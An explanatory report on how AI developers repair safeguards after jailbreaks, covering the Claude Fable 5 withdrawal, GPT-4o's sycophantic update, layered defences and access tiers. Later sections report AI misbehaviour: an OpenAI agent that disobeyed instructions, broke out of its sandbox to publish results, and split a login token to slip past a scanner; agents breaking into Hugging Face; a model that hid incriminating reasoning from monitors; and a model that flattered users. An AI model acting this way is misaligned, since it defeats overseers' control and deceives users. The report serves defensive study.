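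The table assumes, as before, ten attempts a year and attackers who give up after 30 days on average. With working safeguards, about one attempt a year succeeds. The last column shows how many successes the jailbreak adds, including those by attackers whose head start lets them finish after the repair.

| Repair takes effect after | Newcomer's answers by then | Answers needed beforehand to finish in time | Extra successes expected |
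|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 5 | 95 | 0.02 |
| 6 days | 30 | 70 | 0.11 |
| 30 days | 100 | 0 | 0.49 |

These figures are too low if attackers hurry, because an attacker who expects a repair might ask all 100 questions on the first day and save the answers. That is hard when each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but easy when the attacker can write the questions in advance. A daily limit on sensitive requests would help in the second case.

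The repair also has to cover more than the reported jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Blocking one of them would barely delay an attacker who could switch to another.

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its main model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An ordinary red-team test could underrate this protection, because a tester with a working jailbreak might get every request answered before the next daily update. So during the test, the developer also updates the models whenever a tester gets three requests answered. Experts in the example judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day.

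### The one-month grace period

A grace period is the time a developer has to repair a broken safeguard before risk passes an agreed limit. Clymer and colleagues use one month, which they call arbitrary, and test it by simulating a sudden failure.

The simulation starts attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. The researchers ran the simulation many times and measured how the rate of successful attempts changed. The risk was steady before the jailbreak, then rose quickly and settled at a higher level, but it took three months to pass the limit. A developer that responded within a month would therefore have acted in time.

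The result assumes that a jailbroken assistant behaves like one without safeguards, that an attacker's further progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which assistant is available, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt the project or when. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

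The second assumption lets the simulation handle attackers who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears. It calculates how long someone with an unguarded assistant would have needed to reach the same chance of success, then continues from there at the unguarded speed. The printed code seems to count the earlier progress twice. If an attacker's chance of success was 20% before the jailbreak and should be 50% a few weeks later, the code would return 70%. This error would overstate the risk, so correcting it would not be a reason to shorten the one-month period.

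The three-month figure comes from example values, and a shorter project would leave less time. In the 100-answer example, a newcomer can finish in 20 days, so a response that takes a month would come too late to stop even people who started after the jailbreak appeared.

The grace period also starts only when the developer recognises the danger. In the simulation, a developer that took two and a half months to learn of the jailbreak would have two weeks left instead of a month.

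Some safeguards are cheap to break from the start. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of four leading models in 2026, reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Clymer and colleagues' novice has up to $30,000 to spend, so might be able to afford to break even the stronger pair.

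### Harms too fast to repair

In the invented example, a harm that needs only 5 answers takes one day. Even a developer that updates its models every 24 hours may be too late to stop the first attacker. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question, so protection must come from measures already working when the attacker arrives.

Automatic blocking is the most direct response, and it doesn't require a human to notice the attack. If a classifier lets through 10% of harmful requests at random and the system suspends an account at the third flag, an attacker has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five answers before the suspension. But this calculation fails in the most important case, a universal jailbreak, which could get all five requests past the classifier without a flag.

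Restricting access to verified users reduces the number of people who can attempt a jailbreak. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model limits what a jailbreak can unlock. But Clymer and colleagues caution that filtering the training data may not work well when the same knowledge has legitimate uses, and that researchers have found ways around current methods of "unlearning", which try to erase knowledge after training.

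Other measures reduce the damage if an attacker gets help from an AI system. Software companies can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in hospital networks or power stations before anyone exploits them, which was the aim of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the uplift model, these fixes make an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does, but they don't make the AI system harder to jailbreak.

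If these measures are too weak against a fast, severe harm, promising quick repairs does not make release safe. The developer would have to withhold the dangerous ability until the other protections improve.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

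OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and the tests required for release did not measure it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

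The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals during training, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. People often prefer agreeable answers, so flattery could improve both the training reward and the A/B test results. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

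The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

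Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned because the company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let problems such as deception or a harmful personality block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement instead of a score.

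OpenAI could undo this routine update because the old version still worked. Undoing a security repair is harder because it brings back the weakness.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices also need to update AI systems without weakening them. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows a faster route called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

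The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for the plan, which the August 2025 version keeps. The manufacturer first describes the planned changes. It then explains how it will develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that takes another approach must still meet the legal requirements.

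The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it knows how the new version will perform, so it can't lower the mark to get a disappointing update through. The FDA also wants test data that was not used in training, generally from several sites. This helps reveal whether a model works well only on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

According to Healthcare Dive, a plan can cover only changes that are specific, testable and within the device's intended use. A manufacturer that wants to go further generally has to apply again.

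The law also fixes which version of an existing device a new one is compared with. Some new devices get clearance by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must be with the version from before any changes under that plan. AI developers could use a similar rule to keep small losses from building up. Sangfor, for instance, could also require a minimum score relative to its original classifier.

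A developer could write a similar plan for its safeguards. The plan might allow staff to retrain a biology classifier after any new jailbreak, provided that the new version blocks at least 99% of known attacks and wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of a fixed set of harmless questions. (These figures are illustrative.) The developer can't list future jailbreaks, but it can decide in advance how to respond to them and which tests a repair must pass. It would still need to add new attacks to the tests from time to time.

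### The A320 software reversal

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude. The autopilot stayed on, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. The suspected fault was in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt and roll the aircraft.

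The aircraft had the computer's newest software. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025), Airbus found that going back to the previous version removed the risk, though the exact combination of causes was still unclear. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and around 1,000 of the oldest also needed different hardware.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect at the end of 29 November. From then on, an airline had to modify or replace an affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

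The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own order on 28 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered might need the change, at three hours of work each. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed modification.

Airlines completed most of the work within three days of the order, but the order came 29 days after the incident. Finding the cause took far longer than reversing the update. The reversal also led Jetstar and All Nippon Airways to cancel about 90 flights each, and Avianca, which had to modify 70% of its fleet, stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

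EASA issued the order without a full consultation because the danger was urgent. The FAA also skipped advance public comment, but accepted comments until 19 February 2026. In April 2026, EASA held a two-week consultation on a permanent replacement. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, kept the original requirement, defined the affected computers more clearly and allowed airlines to install newer versions without the fault. Airbus had revised its own instructions by 29 November to clarify which aircraft were affected, which suggests that the first version was rushed.

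### Which checks can wait

In an emergency, a developer can release a fix before consulting others or fully explaining the cause, as long as there is good evidence that the fix works. If it returns to an earlier version, it can also shorten the general performance tests, because it already knows how that version behaves. It still has to check that the old version works with everything else that has changed since and does not bring back a dangerous jailbreak.

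A new repair has no such record, so staff can't skip the tests on altered attacks, serious older weaknesses and harmless requests. Much of this testing can be automated and done in hours. Staff also need to know how to withdraw the repair if it goes wrong.

The developer can shorten the gradual release of a new repair but should not skip it. Suppose the developer applies a repair to 1% of a service with 100 million requests a day, where the normal refusal rate is 0.05%. In ten minutes, the repaired version would handle about 7,000 requests and would normally refuse three or four. If the repair had raised the rate tenfold, it would refuse about 35, enough to reveal the problem. Changes in a model's personality take longer to notice. OpenAI needed two days of full public use to recognise the fault in GPT-4o. Retraining the main model is therefore a poor choice for an emergency repair when a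 classifier could block the attack.

If even the shortened tests would take too long, the developer can restrict the affected ability first and test the repair afterwards. This inconveniences honest users, but the developer can lift the restriction later, whereas it can't take back dangerous answers that an attacker already has. Restricting the ability also helps when a security update goes wrong, because staff can prepare a better repair without reopening the original weakness.

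## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn and released again?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer after the US government objected to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic released the model again on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the jailbreak but also blocked more ordinary programming requests than before.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to prevent users from using a skill that the underlying model already had.

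By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did, and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

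On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. An order from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order put both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its foreign employees, could use them, even inside the United States.

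Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m. If the company had already verified who its users were, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who gave a more immediate reason, that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration.

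Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately repair the weakness and disable access.

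People close to Anthropic give a different account. One told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a national security threat. Another told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description and on reporters who had seen the letter.

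The government probably had concerns beyond the jailbreak. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Nolan also lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

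Anthropic and the administration had fallen out months earlier, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same weaknesses. Eight less capable models, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

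Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they resolve only part of the question. If the software that Amazon examined had flaws that were easy to find, strong and weak models would both find them. A better test would apply the jailbreak to software with flaws that Mythos can find and other models can't. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test.

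Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government cybersecurity adviser, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy to carry out but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because defenders need the kind of help the researchers obtained. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

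Moussouris's view carries weight because she had read the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak minor at most, but concedes that this opinion is based on very limited knowledge of the details.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while the government worried about what a jailbroken model with Mythos's skills might produce next. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that Haiku could reproduce one result.

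The government's reported demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass was less reasonable. Many experts told reporters that every current model can be jailbroken in some way, as AISI's tests had also suggested. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing before launch, though it expected that someone eventually would find one. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

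### Doubts about the order's legality

Export controls usually restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical information. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power.

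Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, the department was asked in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) how it distinguished Anthropic's models from other advanced ones, so that developers could tell whether theirs might be next.

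### How Fable 5 came back

The government relaxed the rules for Mythos 5 first. On 26 June, it let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again, and exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if the main concern was who might use the models, because the government knew who the Mythos users were but could not identify the millions of Fable users.

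The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

Before releasing the model again, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

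Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless account monitoring caught them first. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and altered versions may get through more often, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. An honest programmer therefore still gets help, though from a less capable model. But according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find every weakness in Amazon's report without a jailbreak, so after the repair, users asking about those weaknesses may get much the same answer from a different model. The repair would matter much more if the same technique could have unlocked skills that only Mythos has.

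The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't compare it with the benefit.

### The safety margin

Anthropic already blocked many probably harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin. It sorts requests about computer security into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
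|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding weaknesses that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
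| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful), and the developer considers anything above 60 too risky to answer. If it blocks only above 60, a trick that lowers a request's score by 15 points lets through requests that should have scored up to 75. If it blocks everything above 40, the same trick reaches only 55, so the attacker gets answers that the developer considered fairly safe. Honest users whose requests score between 40 and 60 pay for this protection. (These scores are invented.)

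Anthropic puts the Amazon jailbreak in this minor class, calling the result a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the search for known, simple weaknesses better than it fits the exploit demonstration, since Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk. Anthropic can still argue that this demonstration was harmless because weaker models could produce it, but the jailbreak seems to have got past the margin at least once.

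### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute might have been easier to settle if the company and the government had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

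An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score is lower if an expert has to sort the useful answers from the wrong ones.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single weakness scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
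- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting the model to produce a harmless example of a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

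Assessors may raise the provisional level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because one answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, because no quick repair exists, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. The rule prevents a company from assigning a lower level than the total indicates, though the company could still score the axes leniently.

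Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that led a model to it today would rate CJS-0.

A jailbreak's severity score can fall without the world becoming safer, because the scale measures only what that one jailbreak adds. With Log4Shell, defenders gained scanners as well as a warning. But if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every well-guarded model also become less severe on this scale, because attackers can get the same help more easily elsewhere. Every jailbreak could then be rated minor while the total danger grows.

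If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, the jailbreak's capability gain was zero, so it would rate CJS-0 however easy it was to use. The government could have replied that the jailbreak might work on harder targets and deserved a higher level. With the scale, both sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed someone to run the tests and decide.

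Outside testers already struggle to get companies to accept their judgement. According to the proposal in AI Frontiers, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and set repair schedules on their own. Techzine describes the scale partly as Anthropic's attempt to write the industry's rules. The project is less one-sided because Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is involved, but an independent body would be a more credible judge.

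Anthropic still presents the scale as an early draft, and no other company appears to have announced that it has adopted it.

### Promises to the US government

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made four commitments, some of which extend work it was already doing:

1. Before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, along with technical staff to help them.
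2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
3. It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

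The second commitment most directly addresses what went wrong in June, when officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. But the commitments do not settle what evidence the government needs before it orders a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

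### Later reports

Anthropic has also disputed a researcher's separate claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the model's safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material, but Anthropic again conducted this review itself.

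Anthropic says its revised biology classifier flags far fewer harmless requests than the one it used at launch. A different classifier interrupts programmers, so this improvement is not evidence that coding requests now get through more easily.

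## How are changes to the model and to the system around it combined?

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train the classifier that allowed it to bring Fable 5 back. Developers can make smaller changes to the system around a model, such as a new threshold or access rule, within days, and can aim them at a single weakness. Retraining the main model takes longer, but the new behaviour is then in the weights, so it applies wherever the model runs, even where the classifiers aren't switched on.

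### Quick changes and lasting ones

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked mostly on the system around the model. It added classifiers that read the model's activations and used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards did not yet cover. For Astra, it put more work into refusal training.

Classifiers protect only the services where a developer installs them, while training also affects how a model behaves in internal experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents were running without them.

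OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that help separate the two kinds of safeguard. Daybreak is the company's programme for giving approved security professionals fewer restrictions. In an internal test, OpenAI asked its models for advanced hacking help, such as ways to bypass a login, and counted how often they complied:

| Version | Requests completed |
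|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, retrained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference, because the model itself refused nearly everything. But the examples OpenAI published are direct requests. In OpenAI's separate jailbreak tests, Sol refused only 59% of requests, leaving far more for the classifiers to catch.

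Retraining can also have side effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws, and OpenAI thinks this is because the retrained model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's skills, and staff can switch the classifier back on at once.

### A long-running agent at OpenAI

A model can also cause trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company and monitored what it did.

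In one task, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The competition's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they hit this barrier, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result.

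In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss what the model was doing.

OpenAI paused access and changed both the model and the system around it. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained this one to keep following them. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue.

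OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no catch rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. In one of the supposedly minor misses, the model tried to log in to other employees' computing environments. OpenAI also did not report how much the training and the monitor each contributed.

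### Turning incidents into tests and training data

OpenAI made new tests from the agent's failures, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. Other developers can use their monitoring records in the same way. Once staff have confirmed a flagged case, they can rebuild the situation as a test and write training examples from similar situations. They need to keep the tests out of the training data, because a model trained on a test case may pass it without handling new incidents any better.

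After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added honeypots (tempting targets that the model has no permission to attack) to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of tests and Astra in none. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the training of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra released in November, included a simulation of the break-in. A good score on that simulation would therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

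Developers can build tests from ordinary work too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex, its programming tool. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Developers can also add real jailbreaks to refusal training, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that this may not help against some new kinds of attack.

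Privacy promises limit which records a developer can use for training. Anthropic has said that it will not train new Claude models on the business traffic it keeps for 30 days. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their usage data used to train its models. To keep a customer's own words out of the training data, a developer may still be able to learn a trick from a stored conversation and have a language model write new examples of it, as Peng and colleagues did with known jailbreaks, depending on what the developer has promised.

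### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attack has to get past refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, which miss 10%, 5% and 20% of attacks respectively. If these safeguards fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

In practice, the layers' failures overlap. Suppose 2% of attacks defeat every layer for a shared reason, and the three miss rates multiply to 0.001 for the other 98%. The total miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Someone who tries 50 unrelated attacks has about a 5% chance of finding one that works if the total miss rate is 0.1%, and about a 65% chance if it is 2.1%.

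Once there are shared failures, improving the individual layers hardly helps:

| Change | Attacks that get through |
|---|---:|
| None | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% of the other attacks | 2.01% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three layers | 2.01% |
| Halve the shared failures | 1.10% |

Refusal training and classifiers both depend on the text of a request, so splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions can get past both. Developers can also cause both safeguards to fail together if they train the main model and the classifier on the same list of known jailbreaks, because both may then miss the same new one. Tricks that work on the main model may also work on a monitor that is a copy of it.

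Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that use different information. A probe reads activations, an output classifier reads the answer, and OpenAI's monitor for long sessions follows a series of actions. An identity check doesn't depend on the conversation. Human reviewers may recognise an ambiguous case that every automated check gets wrong.

Astra's monitors may share a weakness, because they rely partly on the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. A second monitor that read the same reasoning would probably miss much of what the first one missed. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall, so the weakness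 may rarely matter at present, but the company still wants checks that do not depend on written reasoning.

To measure how often layers fail together, a developer has to collect the attacks that get past one layer and run them against the next. Testing each layer separately is not enough. If refusal training misses 10% of attacks, and a classifier misses 5% of all attacks but 40% of those that got past refusal training, the two layers together miss 4% of attacks (0.10 × 0.40). Multiplying their separate miss rates would have given 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05).

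### Access tiers

A developer can offer one model with different safeguards to different people, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers redirected requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. Members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, got Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned a version of Fable 5 that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the hacking ones, so that someone using a stolen biologist's identity would not also gain a hacking tool.

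In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security work. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes who qualifies:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations of many kinds, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws |
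| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government |

Anthropic tested two of these access levels on 50 attempts at offensive hacking with Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34. Red Team users still face blocks on actions that could cause physical damage or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

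OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that hinder defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models retrained for security research. Sol still refused most advanced requests after OpenAI removed those safeguards, so the company trained a separate model for Red. Anthropic could create Mythos 5 by lifting safeguards from an existing model. This approach is easier to adjust, but it probably makes Fable 5 more dependent on its classifiers.

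OpenAI also used Daybreak to release Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the balance between the benefits for defence and the risks.

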